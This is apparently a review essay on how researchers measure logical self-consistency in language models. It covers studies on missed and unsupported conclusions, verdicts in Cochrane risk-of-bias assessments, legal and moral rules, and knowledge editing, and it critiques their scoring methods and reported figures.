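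Collecting rules by hand is slow. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, a system that replaces these rules with the judgments of a second model. This model reads two sentences and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A solver then weighs these estimates against Macaw's confidence in its answers. The researchers tested two sizes of Macaw on BeliefBank and compared ConCoRD with a version that used BeliefBank's own rules.

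| | No correction | Estimated relations | BeliefBank's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw Large, applicable rules broken | 16.5% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Macaw Large, F1 | 83.1% | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| Macaw 3B, applicable rules broken | 12.9% | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| Macaw 3B, F1 | 85.5% | 93.1% | 90.5% |

The estimated relations improved F1 more than BeliefBank's rules did. With Macaw 3B, they also left fewer of BeliefBank's rules broken than applying those rules directly did. This can happen because the solver may break a rule to keep a high-confidence answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that judging each pair of statements separately may work better than following rules fixed in advance, which seems plausible because these rules have many exceptions.

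ConCoRD improved Macaw Large mainly by removing incorrect yes answers rather than by supplying missed conclusions. Contradictions alone raised the model's F1 to 89.2%, while entailments alone left it at 82.7%, slightly below where it started. The pattern reversed for Macaw 3B, where F1 was 91.7% with entailments alone and 86.5% with contradictions alone.

The uncorrected figures vary between experiments. Macaw Large broke about 28% of the applicable rules in Kassner and colleagues' experiment, but 16.5% in Mitchell and colleagues'. Its F1 also differed, so the model seems to have given different answers, perhaps because the two teams worded their questions differently. Mitchell and colleagues also give different counts for the same database, 4,060 rules and 12,636 statements, without explaining why.

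Both teams count a broken rule whether or not Macaw accepts that rule. A model that affirms "a sparrow is a bird" and denies "a sparrow has feet" breaks the rule "if X is a bird, then X has feet". But if it would also deny that birds have feet, it is only mistaken about birds. In the example that opens the ConCoRD paper, Macaw did affirm that birds have feet. (Cheng and colleagues cite that paper for their example of a magpie without wings, but the paper's example is a sparrow without feet.) Kassner and colleagues suggested also asking the model about the rules, at the risk of adding more wrong answers, but left this for later work.

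### What the Leap-of-Thought scores count

Ward and colleagues did ask about every statement. Their blackbird triples come from Leap-of-Thought, a dataset that Talmor and colleagues published in 2020. They call the link between the general property and the specific one ("a blackbird is a bird") an entailment relation, although it is an ordinary factual premise, and they never ask whether the conclusion follows. Their scoring function is

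$$m=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the model affirms all three statements}\\ 0 & \text{if it affirms the general property and the link but denies the conclusion}\end{cases}$$

Any other pattern of answers drops out, so this score, like tau, cannot detect an unsupported conclusion.

The contrapositive test in their appendix counts the same failures as the main test, because a model can fail either one only by affirming the general property and denying the specific one. The main test divides these failures by the number of cases in which the model affirmed the general property, and the contrapositive test divides them by the number in which it denied the specific one. GPT-4's failure rate is 15.3% on the main test and 12.7% on the contrapositive test.

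Bilateral coherence falls with either failure, so it cannot tell the two apart by itself. But the three published scores together can, for the other models as well as for GPT-4. If a is coherence, b contrapositive coherence and c bilateral coherence, the share of triples with a missed conclusion is

$$x=\frac{c}{\dfrac{a}{1-a}+\dfrac{b}{1-b}}$$

and the share with an unsupported conclusion is 1 − c − x. The last column below uses this to calculate unsupported-conclusion rates for nine of the 14 models. Like the other scores, these rates leave out triples whose link the model rejected.

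| Model | Accuracy | Missed conclusions | Contrapositive failures | Unsupported conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 91.1% | 11.4% | 14.2% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 89.9% | 15.3% | 12.7% | 8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 13% |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.7% | 14.3% | 10.4% | 6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 20.0% | 16.8% | 8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.9% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 5% |
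| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.5% | 24.7% | 16.3% | 4% |
| Claude 2.1 | 75.4% | 26.6% | 21.1% | 21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 71.0% | 27.4% | 15.8% | 20% |

The two failure rates are not closely related. On the main score, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1 each miss about a quarter of their conclusions, but Claude 2.1 leaves about five times as large a share unsupported. Claude Instant misses the fewest conclusions, yet its unsupported rate is three times that of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

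Models that make more factual errors also tend to miss more conclusions (accuracy and coherence have a correlation of 0.83 across the models). Each property in the dataset is true of every member of a category or of none, so the general and specific statements are both true or both false. If a model answers them differently, one answer is wrong. A model that knows more about animals will therefore look more coherent even if it reasons no better.

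### Facts and inferences scored separately

Suppose a model labels "magnets can pick up steel objects" true but "a magnet can pick up a paperclip" false. It may also label "paperclips are plastic" true. It may label "paperclips are steel" true but reject the inference to the conclusion. Or it may label both premises true and the inference valid, yet still label the conclusion false. Correcting the model's facts would fix only the first error. The model's own answers commit it to the conclusion only in the third case.

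*BARDA* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) introduces a dataset that can distinguish these cases. It has 3,000 inferences made up of 9,000 statements, with labels for whether each statement is true and whether each inference is valid. Some valid inferences start from false premises. For example, if magnets could pick up wooden objects, and pencils are made of wood, then magnets could pick up pencils. "Valid" here means that a person would reasonably accept the conclusion if the premises were true, which is looser than entailment.

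Experts had written 500 of the inferences to explain the answers to science exam questions. Entailer generated another 1,000 as arguments for wrong answers to such questions, and GPT-3 generated the remaining 1,500. Crowd workers voted on the labels for the generated inferences, and the researchers kept the inferences with the most agreement.

The researchers asked four OpenAI models whether each statement was true and whether each inference was valid. They counted a conclusion as missed only if the model affirmed the premises, accepted the inference and denied the conclusion.

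| Model | Factual accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Missed conclusions | Invalid inferences rejected when every statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | 74.1% | 63.1% | 1.9% (51 of 2,649) | 10.4% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 80.6% | 78.0% | 7.9% (128 of 1,613) | 34.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | 71.8% | 13.8% (178 of 1,293) | 31.1% |
| GPT-4 | 87.1% | 79.2% | 6.9% (93 of 1,344) | 42.1% |

GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-3 Davinci on factual knowledge but lower on judging inferences, a difference that a single accuracy figure might have hidden. Curie, the weakest model, missed the fewest conclusions because it answered yes to nearly everything. It affirmed all the statements and the inference in 2,598 cases, although only 1,178 cases warranted this.

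The last column of the table is the most troubling for this kind of test, because GPT-4 accepted more than half of the invalid inferences in which every statement is true. One such inference concludes that "armor conducts electricity" from "armor is made of metal" and "metal conducts heat", though neither premise is about electricity. The models seem to judge an inference partly by whether its statements are true, which psychologists call *belief bias*.

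The habit can also hide missed conclusions. GPT-3.5 correctly accepted 90.4% of valid inferences when every statement was true, but only 58.1% when at least one was false. If a model rejects a valid inference because it thinks the conclusion is false, the case is classed as a reasoning error when it might otherwise have been counted as a missed conclusion.

Some apparent factual errors are disagreements over debatable labels. GPT-4 was plainly wrong to deny that humans have hearts, but it was also marked wrong for denying "If you lose weight, you will be happier". Clark and colleagues warn that many of the statements are ambiguous and that all of them concern general science. Their consistency score does not count unsupported conclusions, although their questions provide the data needed to do so.

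### Putting dates and places in order

Researchers can also use transitive relations such as "earlier than", which avoid disputes about exceptions to rules, such as whether every bird can fly. If A came before B and B came before C, then A always came before C. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on three sets of 20 items with dates, and on the relative positions of 20 American cities and of the 50 states plus Washington, D.C.

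The researchers asked about every pair of items in both orders and drew an arrow for each answer, from the earlier item to the later one. If the arrows form a loop, the answers cannot all be right. The researchers then looked for the order of items that left the fewest arrows pointing backwards. The inconsistency score is the number of backward arrows in the best order they found, divided by the number of pairs. Twenty items make 190 pairs, so GPT-4o's score of 4.2% on one set means 8 arrows pointed backwards. A model that always answered "before", whichever item came first in the question, would score 100%.

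| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent | States, east–west | States, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini | 21.9% | 36.8% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 88.2% | 24.0% |

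Lin and colleagues attribute many of the east–west errors to comparisons of negative longitudes, such as whether −82° is east of −91°. But a model that reversed every such comparison would still be perfectly consistent, with east and west swapped. Llama scored 88%, so it must have reversed some comparisons and not others.

A loop of three is a missed conclusion, because two of the model's answers entail a conclusion that its third answer contradicts. The score also counts simpler contradictions, without separating them from loops. In these, the model answers that A came before B and, when asked the other way round, that B came before A. The score does not count unsupported conclusions, which seems right here because such answers can be consistent. For example, "A came before C" follows from "A came before B" and "B came before C", but a model that affirms the conclusion and the second premise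 while rejecting the first has put the items in the order B, A, C.

The researchers also report "inconsistency" for an invented map and a family tree of 11 people, with the necessary facts in the prompt. They explain that these figures are error rates, because they checked each answer against the truth and not against the model's other answers. On the family tree, the rates range from 2% for o4-mini to 84% for DeepSeek-V2. However, DeepSeek-R1 did contradict itself on the family tree when it described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

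### Correct answers and their neighbours

The tests so far score only a few related statements at a time. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 facts about science, culture, society and sport, with an average of 7.84 *neighbour facts* for each: prerequisites of the main fact, consequences of it, or other facts on the same theme. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote candidates, which then went through several rounds of checking, including by experts.

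If a model answers the main question correctly in a share p₀ of samples, and its m neighbour questions in shares p₁ to pₘ, its *neighbour-consistency* score is

$$S=p_0\,(p_1p_2\cdots p_m)^{1/m}$$

A model that is always right about the main fact and three of its four neighbours, but right only half the time about the fourth, scores 0.5 to the power of ¼, or 0.84. If it never gets the fourth right, it scores 0.

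The researchers selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, then compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. They added misleading text before asking the questions again. In one setting, other speakers in a conversation gave a wrong answer or discussed a wrong candidate. In the other, the misleading claims came from a source such as a blog or an academic paper. The table shows how much accuracy fell after one piece of misleading text.

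| Model | Speakers, high score | Speakers, low score | Sources, high score | Sources, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

Facts with well-known neighbours were more resistant to misleading text in every comparison, but this doesn't establish that knowledge of the neighbours protects the main fact. A model's training data probably contains more about a famous scientist than an obscure one, which would help the model both answer related questions and resist a misleading text.

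Xu and colleagues give more prominence to a pilot study in which a Qwen3 model's accuracy on 995 such questions fell from 100% to 33.8%. The effect was much milder in the main experiment, where Qwen3-30B Instruct was still 70.8% accurate even on its low-scoring facts. Written reasoning did not reliably prevent the loss of accuracy. It increased Qwen2.5's loss on low-scoring facts in the conversation setting from 25.7% to 31.6%, whereas asking the model to reconsider its answer reduced the loss to 23.0%.

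Every comparison starts from a correct main answer, so the neighbour score is closer to a test of unsupported conclusions than of missed ones. If the model gets a prerequisite wrong, its main answer is unsupported, at least by that fact. If it gets a consequence wrong, it has failed to make a related inference. An error about a fact on the same theme may be neither. The score combines all three kinds of error, so it can't show how often conclusions are unsupported.

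### The same question after a neutral sentence

Adding text to a question can change a model's answer even when the text isn't misleading. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they remarked that an artist might release an EP in any year. They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 to altered versions, and measured how much the two sets differed on a scale from 0 to 1. Their measure, *cross-contextual consistency* or C3, is 1 minus this difference. They tested 16 models on six benchmarks, and ten more models on one of those benchmarks, a set of high-school statistics questions.

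Stable answers were more often correct. The researchers report the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher C3 than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if C3 were unrelated to correctness. They compare C3 with the usual method of repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree.

| Benchmark | C3 | Repeating the question |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 |
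| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 0.597 | 0.577 |

C3 does better on all four, though neither method is much use on the statistics questions, where many of the models' wrong answers were stable and so got high scores.

Wu and colleagues present C3 as a measure of entailment, treating the question as the premise and the answer as the conclusion. This is a loose use of "entailment", because a model cannot affirm or deny a question. C3 measures only whether one answer stays the same, not unsupported or missed conclusions.

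Ward and colleagues used one fixed response for each statement, so they could have counted a triple as a missed conclusion merely because an irrelevant sentence would have changed one of its three answers. Repeating a question in identical words would not reveal this if the model gave the same answer each time. A study could ask about each premise and conclusion in several neutral contexts and count a mismatch only if it persists across them.

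## Verdicts and their grounds in medicine, law and ethics

Some professions publish the rules by which they reach a verdict. To judge whether a flaw may have distorted a trial's result, medical reviewers answer a fixed list of questions, and a table gives the verdict for each combination of answers. If a model answers the same questions (the premises) and also gives a verdict (the conclusion), researchers can check whether its verdict matches the one the table gives for its answers.

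Researchers who use such a procedure don't have to guess which facts a conclusion depends on, because the profession has already specified them. Each combination of answers leads to exactly one verdict, so a model that reports findings that call for "high risk" but answers "low risk" fails in both ways. It misses the conclusion that follows from its findings and affirms one that they don't support. But professional rules leave room for judgement, so a departure from the procedure is not always a mistake.

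### How reviewers judge a trial

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a tool called RoB 2 for assessing the risk of bias in a trial's result. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes the five *domains* that reviewers look at: how the trial assigned people to groups, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, the measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. For each domain, reviewers answer several *signalling questions* with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". Some questions apply only after certain earlier answers, and reviewers otherwise mark them "not applicable". An algorithm then proposes a verdict for each domain of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall verdict is usually the worst of the five.

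The first domain has three questions. These are the default verdicts in the guidance from Cochrane (2019), with "probably yes" counted as yes and "probably no" as no.

| Was the assignment random? | Was it concealed in advance? | Do differences between the groups suggest a problem? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes or no information | yes | no or no information | low risk |
| no | yes | no or no information | some concerns |
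| any answer | yes | yes | some concerns |
| any answer | no information | no or no information | some concerns |
| any answer | no information | yes | high risk |
| any answer | no | any answer | high risk |

Reviewers may override any of these verdicts if they give a reason. For example, the guidance allows a verdict of low or high risk instead of "some concerns" when a trial had sound random assignment but the groups still differed suspiciously.

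### What the scores measure

In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had ten models assess 626 results from 201 trials, using 22 signalling questions for each result.

The *atomic* score covers only the ten questions per result that depend on an earlier answer. A model gets credit for marking a question "not applicable" when its own earlier answers make the question unnecessary, and for giving any other answer when they make it necessary. The answers don't have to be correct, so a model that wrongly reports that neither patients nor staff knew who received which treatment, and therefore marks the question that depends on this "not applicable", gets full credit.

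The *domain* score is the share of the model's verdicts that match those that Cochrane's rules give for the model's own answers. It does not measure accuracy, because a model can answer every question wrongly and still reach the verdict that the rules give for those answers.

| Model | Atomic score | Domain score | Domain score, departures from treatment only | Results with all five verdicts matching |
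|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 87.6% | 58.5% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9% | 83.9% | 50.2% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 55.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 60.1% | 22.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 51.4% | 49.3% | 3.0% |

The first two columns measure different skills, so the difference between them should not be read as a loss of accuracy from facts to verdicts. Each conditional question begins with its condition, such as "If N/PN to 3.2", so a model can get a high atomic score by following the stated instruction. The prompts that Huang and colleagues print explain how to answer each question but don't include the full map from answers to verdicts, so a model has to recall Cochrane's map or work out an equivalent to get a high domain score.

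Huang and colleagues also describe a "catastrophic" compounding of errors, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 98.9% on the atomic measure but is consistent from beginning to end on only 45.1% of results. A result counts as consistent from beginning to end only if the model passes all 16 checks on it: ten on conditional questions, five on domain verdicts and one on the overall verdict. If Gemini's mismatches in the five domains were unrelated, all five verdicts would be expected to match in 47.2% of results (the product of its five domain scores). They match in 46.8%, so there is no sign that a mismatch in one domain leads to others, and the end-to-end score is low because the model has many checks to pass on each result.

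### One trial, step by step

The domain that covers departures from the intended treatment lowers the scores most. It accounts for 43% to 67% of the mismatches in each of the four commercial models. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessment of a trial in which 19 people received a new programme, delivered partly by a nurse, and 19 received their usual treatment.

1. Did the participants know which group they were in? Yes.
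2. Did the staff know? Yes.
3. Because someone knew, the next question applies. Did being in a trial lead to departures from the intended treatment? No.
4. Did those departures affect the outcome, and were they balanced between the groups? Not applicable, to both questions.
5. Was the analysis appropriate? Yes.
6. If not, could this have had a substantial effect on the result? Not applicable.

The model handled all the conditional questions correctly and gave a verdict of low risk. According to Huang and colleagues, Cochrane's rules give "some concerns" for these answers, so they count the verdict as a mismatch.

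This example may be wrong. Cochrane training slides appear to give "low risk" when nothing about the trial caused departures and the analysis was appropriate. The 2019 guidance supports this, since the only departures that matter for this kind of assessment are those that arose because of the trial. According to the model's answers, there were none, so it is hard to see what concern would remain. If the scoring program makes the same mistake, some of the verdicts counted as mismatches in this domain are correct.

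There is some evidence against that explanation. Huang and colleagues also compared both kinds of verdict with expert reviewers' verdicts. In this domain, the verdicts calculated from the model's answers agreed with the experts more often than its direct verdicts did for seven of the eight models with published figures (67.5% against 56.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). A badly wrong rule would probably not produce such agreement. A faulty rule may still have caused the low scores in this domain, but this has not been established.

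### Why a verdict may not match the findings

A mismatch could mean that the model knew the rule but failed to apply it, that it read the rule differently, or that it reached its verdict without using the findings, and the domain score can't distinguish between these explanations.

Simple failure to draw an inference seems the least likely explanation for the stronger models. When the prompt supplied the five domain verdicts and asked for an overall verdict, all ten models chose the worst of the five in at least 94% of cases, and three did so every time. They evidently knew this rule and could apply it. It is unclear whether they knew the more complicated rules for each domain, because Huang and colleagues did not ask the models to state them. As with the rules about animals and plants, a model has missed a conclusion only if it accepts the rule that leads to it.

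For some weaker models, verdicts calculated from their answers about the supporting premises were clearly better than their direct verdicts. Llama 4 Maverick's direct verdicts agreed with the experts 46.4% of the time, while the calculated ones agreed 66.6% of the time. Its answers often supported the experts' verdict, but the model either could not derive that verdict from them or did not use them.

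A different reading of the rule explains at least some cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated four domains of one trial "some concerns" and the fifth "low risk", then gave an overall verdict of high risk. Huang and colleagues call this a failure to apply the rule. But Higgins and colleagues say that concerns in several domains can justify an overall verdict of high risk if together they substantially lower confidence in the result. In another case, the model answered "no information" when asked whether there was evidence that missing data had *not* biased the result, then answered a question that applies only after a "no". Someone with no information about such evidence might reasonably treat this as having no such evidence.

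Cochrane asks reviewers to explain any verdict that departs from the algorithm. The model outputs that Huang and colleagues print include a quotation for each answer but no reason for the domain verdict, so readers can't tell a justified departure from a mistake.

Huang and colleagues most stress the third explanation, a verdict reached without the findings. They report that strong models often get "the right answer for the wrong reasons", meaning that the direct verdict is correct but the one calculated from the model's answers is not. However, their counts cannot be right. For GPT 5.1, they list 1,219 cases out of 3,129 in which exactly one of the two verdicts was correct. The two verdicts must differ in every such case, but GPT 5.1's domain score implies that they differed in only about 668.

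A better test, which the experiments don't include, would be to change one finding in the trial report and see whether the verdict changes too. In the experiments, the model gives its answers before its verdict in the same reply. This should make it easier for them to agree than in separate conversations, the setting in which the two failures are defined.

### Verdicts and quoted evidence

Huang and colleagues also test the same question in another way, with 1,048 items from 659 trials. They use an older version of Cochrane's tool, in which reviewers quote the sentences that justify each verdict. The model receives numbered sentences from the trial report, picks out the relevant ones and gives a verdict. The researchers compare the sentences it picked with the experts' using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of sentences that both chose divided by the number that either chose.

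They call a correct verdict a "blind guess" if the similarity is below 0.8. By this measure, between 31.6% and 48.3% of all items were blind guesses, depending on the model. The threshold is very strict. If the experts quoted one sentence and the model picks that sentence plus another, the similarity is only 0.5. When the experts quoted three sentences or fewer, only an exact match reaches 0.8. With a threshold of 0.1, Gemini 3 Flash's rate falls from 46.3% to 3.1%, so it rarely gave a correct verdict while citing entirely different evidence from the experts.

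A model that reaches the experts' verdict without picking any of the sentences they quoted isn't necessarily guessing. One item asks about missing outcome data in a trial of treatments for a skin disease. The experts judged the risk low and quoted a sentence about recruiting 256 patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged it low, but picked two other sentences, which explain how the trial handled missing data and which patients it analysed. These look at least as relevant as the experts' sentence.

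When a model did choose nearly the same sentences as the experts, it still gave a different verdict in 18.6% to 40.1% of cases. Huang and colleagues call these reasoning failures. In their example, the model and the experts both cited a remark that everyone in a diabetes trial knew which drug they were taking. The model's verdict was "high risk" and the experts' was "low risk", and the remark alone does not settle who is right. Experts' written grounds can also be incomplete, and in this case the experts had presumably used facts that they did not quote. In a separate test, one model was 61.4% accurate when given only the sentences the experts had quoted, compared with 64.2% when it also had the surrounding text.

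### Exceptions that the law spells out

Laws often list their exceptions, and when they do, an unstated exception cannot explain a mismatch between a model's verdict and its grounds. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested eight models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In an invented example, a pilot needs a medical certificate unless she flies only gliders, but a glider pilot who carries passengers still needs one. The models received the whole rule and the facts of each case, so they did not have to recall either.

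The 225 cases cover two requirements of British immigration law, an invented law on spacecraft and an invented insurance policy. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right verdict in 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases. Simpson and colleagues then repeated each of the seven failed cases ten times, and the model got none of the 70 attempts right. When they tested the same model again in April, it was wrong in about one of the 68 cases.

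The paper also compares the models with a system built by its authors' company, Aethis. That system matched the answer key in all 225 cases, but this was almost guaranteed, because it runs formal versions of the same rules that define the right answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the system would interpret an unfamiliar law correctly.

The models' errors look most like failures to draw an inference, since the prompt contained all the premises. But repeated failure on the same seven cases would also fit a consistent misreading of how the exceptions nest. In the March tests, every wrong verdict either rejected someone who qualified or denied a valid claim. Telling the model to consider each exemption separately reduced these errors on the spacecraft cases from seven to four, but introduced 20 errors of the opposite kind. The instruction seems to have made the model more likely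 to grant exemptions but no better at working out when they applied.

### Moral principles and unstated exceptions

Moral principles rarely come with a list of exceptions. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) start from the concern that a model may state a principle and then violate it, but they measure whether a model's answers to several versions of a moral question agree with each other.

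They wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman with dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote nine questions, three reflecting each of three schools of ethics. Duty-based ethics judges acts by rules, utilitarianism by their consequences, and virtue ethics by the character they express. Every question ended with "Is this morally correct?"

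The researchers and a set of Gemini-based programs translated each answer into *modal logic*, which adds symbols for what is necessary (□), possible (◇) or obligatory (○). One answer about the dementia case said that lying may be compassionate but raises concerns about manipulating a vulnerable person. If L stands for telling the lie, A for its being compassionate and R for its raising those concerns, this becomes

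$$L\to(\Diamond A\wedge\Box R).$$

They then compared the three answers within each school in pairs and counted the pairs that conflicted. These totals follow from their published fractions.

| Questions in the spirit of | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based ethics | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |
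| Virtue ethics | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 |
| Total | 5 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 19 of 108 |

The overall rate is about 18%. The 78% that Nokhiz and colleagues report in their summary represents 7 of 9 pairs, all from the duty-based questions about the dementia case. All three models are small, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

Some of the conflicts seem to come from the translation. In one of Llama's answers about the dementia case, the right choice depends on motives and consequences. In another, it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. Nokhiz and colleagues translate both as "if and only if" statements and find a conflict because the two conditions are not identical, although a person could say both things without contradiction. In a scenario about library funding, Llama's first answer was that favouring small branches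 is "morally justifiable", and a later answer was that favouring busy ones "could be considered morally justifiable". These answers conflict only because the first was translated as an obligation.

The library questions also differ in substance. In one, funding small branches would bring a huge benefit, while in another, sharing the money evenly would reduce total library use. A perfectly consistent utilitarian should answer them differently.

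Suppose, though, that a model affirms that lying is wrong and that the story about the grocery store is a lie, but denies that telling it is wrong. If the principle has no exceptions, the model has missed a conclusion. Many philosophers think it has exceptions. W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that duties such as honesty hold only until a weightier duty overrides them. On his view the two premises don't entail the verdict, and the model's "lying is wrong" may be short for "lying is wrong unless it spares a dying person pointless grief". Simpson and colleagues mention *defeasible logic*, which can represent such principles because, unlike ordinary logic, it allows a new premise to cancel a conclusion that already follows.

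This reply is reasonable, but taken too far it would excuse any inconsistency, since one can always invent an exception after the fact. It also applies only to a mismatch between a principle and a verdict. If the model approves of the lie under one description and condemns it under another, with the facts unchanged, an exception can't explain the difference because it covers the case under both descriptions or neither. The dementia questions come close to testing this, although some are about telling the lie and others about telling the truth.

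Researchers could test whether the exception is real by asking the model, before showing it the case, when lying is acceptable. They could also present a new case that meets the same exception, such as a nurse who comforts a dying stranger with a similar lie. A model that follows a qualified principle should give the same verdict in the new case and change it if the patient is well enough to remember and act on what she hears.

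## Facts added by training and the inferences that should follow

A model that correctly names the British prime minister's spouse may have combined two facts or memorized a sentence that gives the answer. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by training the model on a new statement, often a false one. They check that the model now affirms the statement, then ask about its consequences. If the statement is invented, its consequences are unlikely to appear in the model's earlier training text. A correct answer is then good evidence of inference, provided the researchers did not also train the model on the consequence.

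The same design could show whether a model also acquires premises that support its new answer, but nearly all the questions in these studies are about what follows from the added statement. They therefore measure missed conclusions and related inferences much better than unsupported conclusions.

### A new prime minister

*Knowledge editing* changes a fact in a trained model without retraining the model from scratch. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changing a fact also changes its consequences in the model. In its main example, an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson.

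| Question | Answer before the edit | Correct answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the British prime minister? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Who is Rishi Sunak married to? | Akshata Murthy | Akshata Murthy |
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murthy |

A model that gets the first two right and still answers "Carrie Johnson" to the third has missed a conclusion.

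Zhong and colleagues took 1,868 examples like this from real changes to the database Wikidata between 2021 and 2023. They mostly tested GPT-J, a model from 2021, and kept only examples whose separate facts it could recall. Each example has three wordings of the multi-hop question, and the model passes if it answers any of them correctly.

They compared four ways of making the edit. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the new statement. ROME and MEMIT alter the weights (the numbers learned in training) in layers that seem to store the fact, and MEND uses a second network to compute the changes to the weights.

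| Method | Edited fact right | All separate facts right | Multi-hop question right | Multi-hop, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100% | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 19.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 99.0% | 98.5% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 100% | 97.7% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

After a MEMIT edit, GPT-J could state every separate fact in 98.9% of the examples but answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions, so it missed at least 99.7% of the conclusions whose premises it could state. Before the edit, it missed 65.7%. In a larger set of invented changes, MEMIT inserted 96.2% of the new facts, but accuracy on multi-hop questions fell from 40.5% to 7.0%.

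Zhong and colleagues conclude that these methods hard-code a new answer into the model instead of integrating it with the model's other knowledge. That seems right for ROME and MEMIT, but part of the fall probably has another cause. GPT-J may have learned directly from its training text that the prime minister's wife was Carrie Johnson. If so, that memorized answer becomes wrong after the edit, which exposes an existing weakness at combining facts.

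Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, stores the edits as text and leaves the model unchanged. It splits a question into steps and checks each answer against the stored edits. With GPT-J, it correctly answered 85.9% of the multi-hop questions about real changes when the store held the edit for one example, and 30.7% when it held the edits for all 1,868 examples. As with REFLEX, the model on its own would still give the old answers.

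### Damage to other facts

MQuAKE covers only chains of facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a broader test, RippleEdits, with 4,000 edits in three parts. One edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Cohen and colleagues counted a question only if the edit had worked and the model had given the relevant facts correctly beforehand. These are the average scores for GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

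| What the question tests | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new sibling | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Facts that lead to Prince | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Facts that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

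Cohen and colleagues call the first kind *logical generalization*. *ChainEdit* (2025), a later attempt to improve on these results, reports that this kind is the hardest. The results for ROME and MEMIT fit that claim, but MEND did better on logical generalization than on the other kinds.

The last row affects how to interpret the others. GPT-2 could name Prince's mother before the edit, and the edit should not have changed that answer, yet the model lost more than 60% of such facts. Some failures to draw a consequence may therefore occur because the edit also erased the other premise. Cohen and colleagues checked that premise only before the edit. Zhong and colleagues also checked the separate facts afterwards, so their high rate of missed conclusions is better evidence of a failure to combine facts.

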